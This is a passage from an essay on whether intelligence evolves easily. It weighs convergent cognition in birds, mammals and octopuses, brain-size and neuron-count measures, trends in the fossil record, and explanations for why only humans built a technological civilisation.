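The circuits therefore probably evolved separately, but birds and mammals almost certainly inherited their inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor. Solé and Seoane go too far in *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (2022) when they write that the two kinds of brain evolved "in completely independent ways". Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, makes a better comparison to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025).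 Those wings evolved separately, but from forelimbs that both groups had inherited.

All of this is compatible with complex cognition having evolved separately in crows and apes. Chicks, mice and geckos all have the circuits, so having them is not enough to make an animal clever. The 2025 papers help to settle how much brain circuitry crows and apes had in common before either became clever.

### Would a crow's brain scale?

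Even fully independent origins could be poor evidence about our own. Shulman and Bostrom's scalability caveat is that behaviour like an ape's may come from a brain whose architecture evolution cannot extend to human level. Our existence shows that our ancestors' architecture could be extended, but the same may not be true of the ancestors of crows and octopuses.

Suppose that 99 per cent of the lineages that evolve complex cognition do so with a design that cannot lead to human-level intelligence. If five lineages on Earth besides our own had evolved complex cognition, there would be a 95 per cent chance that all five had such a design. Complex cognition would be easy to evolve, but the kind that can lead to human-level intelligence would be rare.

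A dead end could also affect a whole planet. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the first nervous system to evolve fills all the niches and so prevents a better design from evolving. If nervous systems evolve quickly but usually have the wrong design, many planets will have animals and few will have anything like people. We couldn't detect this from the timing of evolution on the successful planets.

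Testing crows on more of the usual puzzles can't show what their brains could become. It would help to know whether crow and ape brains solve problems in the same way. Inherited similarities would make us more confident that the crow's design scales, but they would also make the crow a less independent test. Large differences would do the reverse. The best evidence would be similar designs that evolved separately.

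The sensory circuits of birds and mammals may be such a case. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues simulated simplified random networks that grew on the chick's schedule and on the mouse's, and found that both developed similar spontaneous activity. They suggest that the demands of the task limit which circuits work well. But the simulation would give the same result if birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor and only its development had changed.

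Solé and Seoane argue more generally that mathematical constraints push brains towards the same solutions. One of their examples involves no common descent. Researchers trained artificial neural networks to recognise objects and found individual units whose activity correlated with that of neurons in the human visual system. The comparison is not fully independent, because engineers had borrowed the networks' layered structure from neuroscience, but training produced the individual units' responses. This is decent evidence that there are only a few good ways to process images. It is much less clear whether the same is true of planning or reasoning, the abilities that would have to scale.

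Another test would compare small-brained and large-brained species within one lineage. If flexibility keeps improving as the same type of brain gets bigger, the design scales at least that far. A plateau would be harder to interpret, because flight limits the weight of a crow's brain and a short life limits what an octopus can learn, regardless of how well their brain designs scale. A more direct test would be to map the circuits a crow or an octopus uses to solve problems, simulate them, and see whether larger versions perform better. Nobody is yet close to doing this for the whole brain of either animal.

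The doubt is greatest for octopuses. Solé and Seoane describe an octopus brain with layered maps somewhat like those of a cortex, plus eight more clusters of neurons that control the arms autonomously. We have no idea whether an octopus with a larger version of this nervous system would reason better or only coordinate its arms better.

### What each pair of lineages shows

In the table, a stretch of evolution is "easy" if it probably did not require extraordinary luck, given conditions on Earth and assuming that the two lineages' brains are alike in the ways that matter. None of the pairs tests whether the step from complex cognition to human-level intelligence was easy.

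| Pair | Stretch that seems easy | Earlier steps that could still be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Apes and capuchins | From an early monkey to complex cognition | The primate brain and everything before it |
| Crows and parrots | From an early bird to complex cognition | The bird pallium and everything before it |
| Apes and dolphins or elephants | From a small-brained early mammal to complex cognition | The neocortex and everything before it |
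| Apes and crows or parrots | From a reptile-like animal with a simple pallium to complex cognition | The pallium, its inhibitory neurons and everything before them |
| Apes and octopuses | From a worm with a simple nervous system to complex cognition, if octopuses qualify | Neurons, and any unknown feature of the worm that made large brains possible |
| Comb jellies and other animals | From animals without neurons to a simple nervous system, if neurons evolved twice | The origin of animals, and the molecular parts that both kinds of neuron use |

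Octopuses cover by far the longest stretch in which complex cognition evolved, but their abilities and design are also the most in doubt, so birds are the more reliable test. Without octopuses, the stretch we can call easy begins about 320 million years ago instead of at least 560 million, and the evolution of the vertebrate brain between those dates could have taken a great deal of luck.

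## Have brains grown larger over the history of animal life?

The largest brains relative to body size have become much larger over the past 500 million years. Frank Drake, who conducted the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1960, thought this suggested that evolution tends to produce intelligence. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) quotes his view that brains had become steadily more capable in all varieties of animals, and that even mass extinctions did not set them back.

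Comparing living animals does not settle whether the early vertebrate brain took much luck to evolve. A general tendency for lineages to evolve larger brains would suggest that it did not. But the largest brains can become larger over time even if most lineages have no such tendency, and brain size is an imperfect guide to intelligence.

### The encephalization quotient

Large animals usually have large brains, partly because a large body takes more neurons to run. Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and fossil animals, allowed for this with the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. His formula for mammals, with both masses in grams, is

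EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

An average living mammal has an EQ of 1. A 65 kg person has an expected brain mass of 194 g and an actual brain mass of about 1,350 g, which gives an EQ of 7.0. A 45 kg chimpanzee has an expected brain mass of 152 g and an actual brain mass of about 400 g, which gives an EQ of 2.6.

Researchers disagree about the exponent. Jerison favoured 2/3, because a body's surface area grows with the 2/3 power of its volume and he thought the brain had to handle signals from that surface. Later studies of more species often found an exponent nearer 3/4, which is also the usual exponent for metabolic rate. The choice matters most for very large and very small animals. If the two formulas agree for an animal of 1 kg, the expected brain of a 5,000 kg elephant is about twice as large with an exponent of 3/4 as with 2/3, so the elephant's EQ is about half as high.

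In 2024 Chris Venditti and colleagues compared about 1,500 species of mammal and found that no single exponent describes how brain mass increases with body mass. The increase is slower among large mammals than among small ones. If they are right, a formula with a fixed exponent predicts too large a brain for elephants and whales, which makes them look less encephalized than they are.

Even with a better formula, EQ can rank species in the wrong order. A gorilla with a 500 g brain and a 120 kg body has an EQ of 1.7, while a squirrel monkey with a 24 g brain and a 700 g body has an EQ of 2.5. Yet great apes do better than small monkeys on most laboratory tests. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, conclude from earlier comparisons that brain mass alone predicts cognitive performance in nonhuman primates better than brain mass corrected for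 body size. The self-control tests described above also support this conclusion.

EQ can also change because the body changes. A dwarf elephant that lived on Sicily about 500,000 years ago had an EQ of around 4, according to Mussini, about the same as a dolphin's. It descended from much larger elephants, and it is unclear to what extent its brain stayed large only because an elephant brain needs a minimum size to work. In 2021 Jeroen Smaers and colleagues compared 1,400 living and extinct mammals and found that many changes in relative brain size resulted largely from changes in body size. The Natural History Museum's *Study shows how mammals evolved to have bigger brains* quotes one of the researchers, who for this reason warns against inferring a species' cognitive ability from its relative brain size.

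### What neuron counts add

Birds are a problem for any measure of intelligence based on brain mass. Onur Güntürkün, a neuroscientist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), says that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain.

Birds' neurons are small and tightly packed. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method of counting neurons in which researchers dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the neurons' nuclei and count them in small samples. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used it on 28 species of bird and found that parrots and songbirds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A raven's brain weighs about 14 g and has 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium. A rhesus macaque's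 brain weighs six times as much, but its cortex has only about 1.7 billion.

A chimpanzee's cortex probably has 6 or 7 billion neurons. Counting neurons therefore reduces the difference between ravens and chimpanzees from nearly 30-fold to about sixfold.

Neuron counts also help to explain why elephants, with brains three times as heavy as ours, are not obviously cleverer than we are. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons and a human about 86 billion, but about 98 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Its cortex has fewer than 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours. However, researchers using a different counting method estimated that a pilot whale's cortex has 37 billion. If that estimate is right, we can't reliably rank species' intelligence by counting cortical neurons either.

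The counts also suggest that large changes were rare. In 2022 Kristina Kverková and colleagues compared reptiles, birds and mammals, and found only four major shifts in the relation between neuron numbers and brain size in more than 300 million years. Two happened early in the bird and mammal lineages, one in each. The other two came later, one in monkeys and apes and one in a large group of land birds that includes crows and parrots. This looks more like a few jumps than a steady increase, although both of the later jumps led to clever animals.

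### Passive and driven trends

A rise in maximum brain size is weak evidence that evolution favours larger brains. Suppose brains are equally likely to grow or shrink in each lineage. The first animals with nervous systems had almost no brain, so their descendants' brains could grow much more than they could shrink. As lineages multiply and their brain sizes change in either direction, the largest brains get larger while most stay small, which is called a passive trend. In a driven trend, something such as natural selection makes increases more common than decreases across the whole group.

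The palaeontologist Daniel McShea proposed tests in 1994 that can tell the two apart.

| Measurement | Passive trend | Driven trend |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value | Rises | Rises |
| Average | Rises as the range widens | Rises with the whole range |
| Smallest value | Stays near the lower limit | Rises |
| Descendants compared with ancestors | Increases and decreases equally common, except near the limit | Mostly increases |

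The smallest brains have not grown. Jellyfish still have no brain, roundworms have only a few hundred neurons, and clams have lost the heads their ancestors had. For animals as a whole, a passive trend is the better explanation. But a trend can be passive among all animals and driven within a smaller group, so the same tests are worth applying to mammals and birds.

### What the fossils show

Brains rarely fossilise, but researchers can estimate their size from the cavity in a skull. This works well for mammals and birds, whose brains nearly fill the cavity, and less well for most reptiles.

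The palaeontologist Dale Russell published the best-known curve for animals in general in 1983. He plotted the highest EQ known from each period and, as Mussini reports, fitted the equation

ln EQ = 0.0135 × (531 − t) − 6.23

where t is the number of millions of years before the present. On this curve the maximum doubles every 51 million years and reaches about 2.6 today, so humans lie far above it. The oldest part of the curve is the least reliable, because Russell used living lancelets, lampreys and coelacanths to stand in for extinct relatives. In any case, he plotted only the maximum, which rises in both kinds of trend.

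Studies of particular groups are more informative. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues (2022) scanned newly discovered skulls of mammals that lived soon after the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. These mammals' relative brain size fell at first, because body size increased faster than brain size. About 10 million years later, several lineages independently began to evolve larger brains. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that large bodies were enough for mammals to succeed while there were empty niches, and that larger brains became useful when competition increased. This contradicts Drake's idea that extinctions favour the cleverest animals, but it is good evidence that something favoured larger brains later.

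The evidence from whales is mixed. Lori Marino and colleagues (2004) estimated brain and body size in 36 fossil species spanning 47 million years. They found one large increase in relative brain size when toothed whales evolved about 35 million years ago, and another by 15 million years ago in the group that includes dolphins. Mussini reports that EQ rose from less than 0.5 in the common ancestor of whales and hippos to between 4 and 5 in some dolphins. But the first increase came with a decrease in body size. Stephen Montgomery and colleagues (2013) found strong trends towards larger brains and larger bodies in whales, but also widespread decreases in EQ. In primates, by contrast, they found a strong trend towards larger brains relative to body size.

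Elephants started with an even lower EQ. *Moeritherium*, an early relative that lived about 35 million years ago, had an EQ of around 0.2. Brain and body grew together for several million years, and EQ began to rise steadily only about 30 million years ago. The common ancestor of living elephants and mammoths probably had an EQ about ten times that of *Moeritherium*. However, relative brain size fell in some extinct branches of the family.

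Daniel Ksepka and colleagues (2020) compared brain size relative to body size in more than 2,000 living and extinct species of birds and other dinosaurs. Relative brain size did not increase significantly when flight evolved. The large shifts came after the other dinosaurs died out, and the early ones happened mostly because bodies shrank. Parrots reached their high relative brain size mainly by becoming smaller. Crows and their relatives grew larger, but their brains grew faster than their bodies.

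The best test for a driven trend is to compare many lineages without choosing them for their large brains. When Venditti and colleagues did this for mammals, they found bursts of change in both directions. Bats rapidly evolved smaller relative brain sizes early in their history. Relative brain size tended to increase over time only in primates, rodents and carnivores. According to Cosmos' *How mammals evolved big brains*, Smaers and colleagues found that the largest changes followed the extinction of the dinosaurs and a period of climate change more than 20 million years ago.

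One reason for the decreases is that large brains use a lot of energy, and animals that have them usually mature late and reproduce slowly. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues estimated general cognitive ability in 68 extinct primates from their brain volumes and found that species with higher scores were on shorter branches of the evolutionary tree. They infer that cleverer species die out sooner. But they also found that cleverer lineages split into new species more often, which would also shorten the branches, so this is fairly weak evidence that cleverer species face a higher risk of extinction.

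### Would elephants see a trend in noses?

Lineweaver, an astrophysicist, argues that the apparent trend towards intelligence is an artefact. He criticises a graph by Jerison that shows relative brain size rising over 200 million years in the lineage that led to humans. He says we chose to measure brains because ours are extreme. The ancestors of any species with an extreme trait will usually have had less of it, so the trait will seem to have increased over time.

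He illustrates this with the "nasalization quotient", the ratio of nose length to body length. This ratio would show a long rise if plotted for the elephant's ancestors, but that wouldn't show that animals in general evolve towards long noses, because most lineages that separated from the elephant's kept noses of much the same size. Jerison's graph also uses one line for dolphins or humans and one line for thousands of early mammal species, which makes the few lineages with large brains look more typical than they are.

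This is a decisive objection to treating our own ancestry as evidence of a general trend. It also applies to whales, elephants and crows if researchers study them because they have large brains, but not to a survey of mammals of all kinds. Venditti and colleagues' results fit Lineweaver's claim that there is no universal trend, but they also show a tendency towards larger brains in rodents, which are the largest order of mammals and one that nobody would single out for intelligence.

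Lineweaver accepts that EQ rose in birds, dolphins, and hoofed and carnivorous mammals after they separated from our lineage, but he attributes this to shared ancestry. These animals inherited heads, small brains and a set of genetic "toggle switches", so they could respond to new conditions in only a limited number of ways, one of which was to grow a larger brain. This is a version of the early-barrier reading, and a fair reason to doubt that life elsewhere would evolve larger brains. However, inherited switches explain only why these lineages could evolve larger brains, not why several of them did while most of their relatives with the same switches did not.

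### The test from isolated continents

If evolution heads towards human-like intelligence, animals on continents that drifted apart should each have moved towards the "intelligence niche" that humans now occupy. OpenMind's *Why Do Big Islands Give Rise to Such Unique Creatures* (2022) describes Lineweaver's example of Australia, where land animals evolved largely alone for 55 to 100 million years and nothing like a human appeared. A passage quoted in the online discussion *On the unlikelihood of intelligent life* adds New Zealand, Madagascar, India and South America, and claims that in half a dozen such cases of isolation, lasting from 10 to 100 million years, evolution produced nothing more human-like than the animals it started with.

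That claim is too strong. The ancestors of capuchins and other New World monkeys crossed from Africa to South America while it was an island continent. By Mussini's figures, the common ancestor of New World monkeys had a relative brain size close to that of tarsiers, which are small solitary primates. Capuchins and spider monkeys have independently evolved relative brain sizes about three times as large. Australia also has a better record than its mammals suggest, because songbirds, the group that includes crows, probably originated there.

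Islands seem to favour larger brains in birds more generally. Charuchandra, in *Image of the Day*, reports a study of 11,554 brains from 1,931 species, which found that birds on oceanic islands have larger brains than their mainland relatives. This may be because island birds can't easily leave when food runs short, so they have to solve the problem where they are.

None of these places produced human-level intelligence, and we can't explain Australia's case simply by pointing to its marsupials. Vera Weisbecker, one of Smaers's co-authors, says in Cosmos that marsupial brains have a similar relationship with body size to those of bats, shrews and some rodents. But six failures is a small sample. Suppose six continents were each isolated for 50 million years, and human-level intelligence was equally likely to evolve in any year. If the expected wait on each continent were 100 million years,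 all six would fail 5 per cent of the time. If it were 200 million years, all six would fail 22 per cent of the time. Six failures are therefore good evidence against an expected wait of 10 or 20 million years, but they are too few to distinguish a wait of a few hundred million years from one of many billions.

The test is also unfinished. In The Conversation's *What biological clocks and geological rocks tell us about life in space*, two astronomers describe comparing genetic estimates of when animal groups separated with geological dates for the break-up of the continents. The dates agreed, so it is fairly well established how long the animals on each continent evolved separately. The astronomers had not yet measured how far those animals had moved towards the intelligence niche.

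### Why are clever animals so recent?

Mussini draws a more optimistic conclusion from the timing. He also looks beyond living animals for earlier ones that might have been on the way to a civilisation, and finds none. Troodontids, small dinosaurs that people have imagined evolving into humanoids, had relative brain sizes like those of chickens and ostriches. Flying reptiles had lower EQs than any living bird. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of mammals that lived about 255 million years ago, had an EQ of only 0.52, though this was three times that of its close relatives.

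Octopuses seem to be an exception. Lineweaver remarks that after 600 million years of evolving separately from us, they do not seem close to building radio telescopes. But as Mussini points out, their intelligence is much younger than their lineage. The nautilus brain, which probably resembles that of early cephalopods, is a fairly simple ring of nervous tissue. The vampire squid, a deep-sea relative of octopuses, has a small smooth brain, while several coastal octopuses have folded brains that probably evolved recently and more than once.

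A claim about *Tyrannosaurus* challenged this late timing. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated that its forebrain had around 3 billion neurons, more than a baboon's cortex, and suggested that its cognition was comparable. If so, something close to complex cognition existed before the dinosaurs died out. She had assumed that its neurons were packed as densely as those of some living birds. In 2024 Kai Caspar and colleagues replied that the density was uncertain and that she had overestimated the size of the forebrain, partly because a large reptile's brain does not fill its skull. Their estimates ranged from about 250 million neurons, if the density was like that of living reptiles, to less than 2 billion. They also argued that neuron counts are a poor guide to how an extinct animal behaved. Their estimates are more plausible than hers, but the wide range shows that we can learn little about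 a dinosaur's intelligence from its skull.

If the late timing is real, a simple explanation is passive spread. Suppose the logarithm of EQ changes randomly in each lineage, so that its standard deviation grows with the square root of time. Suppose also that complex cognition requires a value that, after 270 million years, is four standard deviations above the starting point. Only about one lineage in 30,000 will have reached that value by then. After 540 million years, the same value is only 2.8 standard deviations above the start, and about one lineage in 430 will have reached it. Doubling the time makes clever animals about 70 times as common, without any selection for intelligence.

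In *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame* (2011), the ecologist Marc Bogonovich set out a way to test this diffusion hypothesis. According to Mussini, Bogonovich's models suggest that diffusion alone may be too slow to produce the exponential rise that Russell described, so something else must have made the rise steeper. One candidate is the spread of flowering plants, which made more food available on land and may have helped animals get enough energy to support large brains.

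Mussini prefers his argument that if the number of species grew exponentially, so did the number of lineages that could evolve intelligence. But palaeontologists disagree about whether diversity grew this way or levelled off, because younger rocks preserve more fossils, which can make recent diversity look higher than it was. Mussini accepts that if diversity levelled off, the late cluster would need a special explanation. The effect of diversity may also be smaller than he supposes. In the example above, doubling the number of lineages only doubles the expected number of clever ones, while doubling the time multiplies it by about 70.

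Whatever steepened the curve, the general pattern fits Bogonovich's "long-fuse" model, in which changes accumulate over hundreds of millions of years while intelligence has almost no chance of evolving, and the chance then rises quickly. In the rival kind of model, intelligence depends on a rare event that is equally likely in any year once its preconditions exist. If complex cognition had been equally likely to evolve at any time in the past 500 million years, the chance that toothed whales, elephants, corvids and parrots would all have evolved it in the last 100 million would be only 1 in 625. This is evidence for a long fuse, but weaker evidence than it appears, because earlier clever lineages may have died out without leaving recognisable traces.

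The data therefore favour a passive trend among animals as a whole, with driven increases in some groups of mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out. Lineweaver is right that there is no universal push towards larger brains. But complex cognition doesn't need one, because it can evolve repeatedly if brain size varies in enough lineages for long enough and some of them benefit from larger brains. The increases in mammals and birds are some evidence against a severe barrier between early members of these groups and their cleverest descendants. The data are much less informative about the origin of the vertebrate brain, for which Russell's curve uses living species in place of extinct ones.

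Any trend toward larger brains is poor evidence that larger brains lead to human-level intelligence. Toothed whales were the most encephalized mammals for many millions of years, until hominins overtook them within the past few million years, and they did not develop open-ended cumulative culture in that time.

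## Why has only one lineage built a technological civilisation?

Several lineages evolved complex cognition and remained at that level for millions of years, while one went on to build cities and radio telescopes. There are five main explanations, each with different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The step beyond complex cognition is improbable | Clever lineages that never take it, however long they last |
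| The step rarely pays | Costs that rise faster than benefits as a lineage gets cleverer |
| The step needs a rare combination of traits | Other clever lineages that each lack something essential |
| The first species to take the step shuts out the rest (pre-emption) | A first success soon after the preconditions appeared |
| Earlier cases left no trace | Gaps in the fossil record large enough to hide them |

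Major drawbacks and the need for a rare combination of traits are both reasons why the step might be improbable. Pre-emption and lost evidence are alternatives to improbability, because either could make an easy step seem to have happened only once. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same division for all evolutionary singularities, the traits that evolved only once as far as anyone knows.

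### A threshold in culture

Nobody could invent a radio telescope alone, so Mussini treats open-ended cumulative culture as a minimum requirement for advanced technology. He sees a hint of it in New Caledonian crows, whose tools vary from place to place in ways that look like successive modifications of one ancestral design. But the crows' tools have not kept improving as ours have.

A simple model shows how a small difference in copying could produce such a large difference in results. Suppose that each generation learns a fraction f of the ideas that the previous one had, derives b new ideas from each old one, and thinks of a more from scratch. If one generation has K ideas, the next has

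K′ = (f + b)K + a

When f + b is less than 1, knowledge levels off at a / (1 − f − b) ideas, where the population forgets ideas as fast as it gains them. When f + b is more than 1, knowledge keeps growing. The table shows what happens to a population that starts with no ideas when a is 1 and b is 0.05.

| Fraction of ideas passed on (f) | Ideas after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 20 |
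| 0.94 | 100 |
| 0.96 | 2.1 million |

Improving copying from 90 to 94 per cent gives the population five times as many ideas. Improving it further, to 96 per cent, gives the population about 21,000 times as many.

The numbers are illustrative, and real knowledge can't grow like this for ever, because memory and population size limit it. But a more detailed model gave a similar result. In 2012 Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland simulated populations that invented, modified, combined and lost cultural traits, and found that small changes in how accurately traits were copied could be enough to start cumulative culture.

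Experiments also suggest that other animals learn less well from each other than humans do. In the same year, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchins and young children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the final stage. No capuchin reached it in 53 hours. Many of the children reached it within two and a half hours, and those who did had received more help and instruction from other children, and imitated them more, than those who didn't.

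If there is such a threshold, the enormous gap between what humans and chimpanzees have built doesn't imply an enormous gap between their brains. But the model leaves open how hard it is to evolve slightly better copying, so the step could be small and still very improbable.

### Was the last step improbable?

Mussini doubts that the change from something like a chimpanzee to modern humans is what makes civilisations rare, because it happened so quickly. It took 5 to 10 million years, whereas hundreds of millions or billions of years separate the major transitions in the history of life. But a change that is quick once it begins may still take a very long time to begin, just as a lottery draw is over in a minute but someone who plays every week may wait thousands of years to win.

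His better argument is that most of the ingredients of human evolution also occur in other animals. Capuchins in savanna-like habitats come down to the ground, walk on two legs while carrying stones, and use the stones to get at food. Young capuchins learn this from others. When monkeys pound stones together, they accidentally produce flakes almost identical to some objects that archaeologists had taken for early cutting tools. Our ancestors' first stone technology may therefore have needed little more than a new use for flakes they were already making by accident.

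The human brain doesn't seem to have required large genetic changes. In *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence*, Arold (2021) describes it as more or less a scaled-up primate brain, which grows large because its rapid foetal growth continues into infancy. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave mouse embryos a human-like pattern of activity in a single gene, *Pax6*. The mice developed more of the cells that produce neurons, as primates do. The experiment didn't measure intelligence, but it suggests that evolution can enlarge a cortex by adjusting genes that all mammals have.

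This is decent evidence that no single part of the change was extraordinary, but much weaker evidence that the change as a whole was ordinary, because many unremarkable changes may rarely occur together, or their benefits may rarely outweigh their drawbacks.

### What large brains cost

A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its resting energy. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated that the brain uses the equivalent of two-thirds of the body's resting energy at around the age of five, when the body grows unusually slowly. A large brain therefore delays reproduction, and an animal that matures late needs a long life to make up for it.

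An experiment on guppies shows the trade-off directly. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred some lines for larger brains and others for smaller ones. After two generations, brains were about 9 per cent larger in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines. Females from the large-brained lines did better on a test of learning about numbers, but these lines had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

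Flexibility has other disadvantages. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, Dornhaus compares cactus bees, which inherit the ability to recognise and handle one kind of flower, with bumblebees, which learn to get food from almost any. A young bumblebee wastes time and makes mistakes that a cactus bee avoids. Learning gives no advantage if the best behaviour stays the same for many generations, or if the environment is so unpredictable that what an animal learns soon becomes useless. Natural selection favours learning only between these extremes, and only until the disadvantages of learning more outweigh the benefits.

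The threshold in culture could make this problem worse. If the large benefits of accumulated knowledge arrive only above 95 per cent fidelity, as in the model, a lineage at 90 per cent gains little from a slight improvement. If larger brains are a net disadvantage now, natural selection won't favour them for benefits that culture would bring only 100,000 years later.

Arold doubts that energy is the main obstacle. Animals can eat richer food, process it with tools or move more efficiently, and cleverer animals do these things better. Powered flight also requires profound changes in metabolism and anatomy, yet it evolved several times. He proposes instead that human-like intelligence requires emotional and social complexity, which becomes more harmful as it develops. This negative feedback would usually stop a lineage before it reached our level.

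His main example is the capuchin, whose mix of cleverness and aggression lets it get food that most animals can't. But capuchins spend a great deal of time on unproductive social activities, including a "game" of poking each other's eyeballs, and fights with other capuchins are their leading cause of death. He also points to humans' high rates of mental illness, and suggests that genes that help build complex brains may make them more fragile. Intelligence can also harm a species through its effects on the environment. On some islands in Thailand, macaques use stone tools to eat shellfish so efficiently that they severely deplete the supply. As the shellfish get smaller, the macaques use smaller tools, and eventually the skill may stop being worth having.

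The macaques are good evidence that a successful technology can undermine itself. The rest of the argument is speculative. Violence can be the leading cause of death in a species that has few other dangers, so it need not outweigh the benefits of being clever. Mental illness is common in humans, but natural selection would act against the genes behind it only if they reduced the number of surviving descendants overall. Arold must also explain how humans escaped the feedback. His untested suggestion is that our ancestors' brains grew quickly while they lived at very low densities, around 10 people per 100 square kilometres, which spared them much of the conflict that cleverness brings.

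### An ornament like a peacock's tail?

Sexual selection could produce a large brain even if the brain did not help its owner survive. If animals prefer mates with some trait, that trait can become extreme and burdensome, like a peacock's tail. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed that human intelligence evolved this way, and Dornhaus considers this the most plausible explanation. It would account for why the human brain evolved so quickly, and also for why such evolution is rare, because which trait a species comes to prefer is largely arbitrary.

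She also argues that survival benefits can't be the whole explanation, because many large mammals live on the African savanna without anything like human intelligence, and early human populations did not grow as brains expanded. But a trait can spread through a population of constant size if individuals with it leave more offspring than those without it. The lack of growth is therefore weak evidence that intelligence had no practical use.

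The human brain is also unlike a typical sexual ornament. Among peafowl, only the males have long tails, which grow when the birds are ready to mate. In humans, both sexes have large brains, which reach most of their adult size in early childhood, when they use the most energy and can't attract a mate. Mutual mate choice could explain why both sexes have large brains, but not why the brain grows so early. Sexual selection may well have contributed to wit or song, but it is less convincing as the main explanation for a brain that children need for learning.

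### Hands, land, fire, company and childhood

Other clever animals may lack something essential. Dolphins have complex societies and long childhoods, but they have no hands and can't light fires underwater. Octopuses have eight dexterous arms, but most live for only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they can't pass much knowledge on to their young. Crows make tools with their beaks, so fairly complex technology doesn't require hands, but a 300-gram bird would struggle with heavy work such as smelting metal.

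The traits needed for a technological civilisation are related. Animals with long childhoods have more time to learn, and animals that live in groups have more to learn from. Multiplying the probabilities of the traits as if they were unrelated can therefore make the combination seem too rare. For example, if one lineage in ten had each of five necessary traits, this calculation would give only one lineage in 100,000 with all five. Arold concludes that early hominins' combination of free limbs, a grasping hand, social life and tool use is uncommon but not unique. He adds that nobody can yet tell which traits a lineage must have at the start and which it can acquire later.

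The most informative lineages are therefore those that lack the fewest of the traits technology may require. Elephants live on land in complex societies, mature slowly and have a trunk that can handle unfamiliar tools. Chimpanzees and capuchins have similar advantages, including hands. None of these animals controls fire, but that may be a result of their limited intelligence rather than its cause. The need for a rare combination of traits can explain why dolphins and octopuses have not built a technological civilisation, but it explains less well why other primates have not.

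Any species that built the first civilisation could also conclude that the peculiarities of its own body were necessary. Hands, land and fire matter most for technological intelligence. A dolphin-like animal might have human-level intelligence and a rich tradition of knowledge about the sea, yet never smelt metal.

### Vermeij on lost evidence

Improbability is the usual explanation for a trait that evolved only once. Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, tested this by comparing 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The supposedly unique ones, which according to Live Science include the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language, were on average significantly older than the earliest known cases of the repeated ones.

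Vermeij argued that evidence of an innovation evolving more than once disappears with time. To see how easily this could happen, he looked at three innovations in molluscs that had each evolved many times. Depending on the innovation, between 28 and 71 per cent of the origins were in groups of five or fewer species. If such a group dies out, an innovation that evolved twice may appear to have evolved only once.

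The cell structures that plants use for photosynthesis are an example. Mills and colleagues explain that these structures descend from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago, and that biologists long regarded this event as unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from different bacteria between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

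The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler argued that a trait that depends on many genes is unlikely to vanish without leaving traces in the descendants of the species that had it. That is true if those species have living descendants, but the argument doesn't apply if the whole group is extinct.

Vermeij's other explanation is competition from the first lineage. The capture of energy from sunlight is a good example. It evolved separately in two kinds of microbe, one using chlorophyll and the other a pigment called retinal. According to *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, the two systems use light in complementary ways and together fill the niche. This competition may have prevented other systems from evolving, even if they could have evolved easily without it.

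These cases show that an innovation can look unique without being improbable, but we can't infer from the age difference how often this happens. Ancient innovations could also be unique because they were hard to evolve. Some, like the genetic code, are so basic that every later organism inherited them, so there was no selection pressure to evolve them again.

Human language fits the theory of lost evidence badly, because it is the one recent item among Vermeij's mostly ancient singularities. Archaeologists have found large numbers of bones and tools from our extinct relatives, so they would probably have found traces of another toolmaking lineage of the same age. Language that originated tens of millions of years ago would be easier to miss, because it leaves no fossils and a lineage with only one or a few species is especially likely to disappear. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports that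 Vermeij expects language to evolve again if history were rerun, because it is such a good idea. His argument rests on the usefulness of language, and his data on older traits do little to support it.

### The Silurian hypothesis

Even an industrial civilisation might be hard to detect millions of years later. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked what would remain if another species had built one long before us. Human industry is only about 300 years old, while complex life has existed on land for about 400 million years.

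Looking for buildings and machines would be a poor way to search for an earlier civilisation. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface, and the oldest large area of exposed land, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Hardly any sea floor is older than 170 million years. Few animals fossilise, and a species that lasted no longer than ours has so far might leave no fossils. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we would probably never find objects or skeletons from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old.

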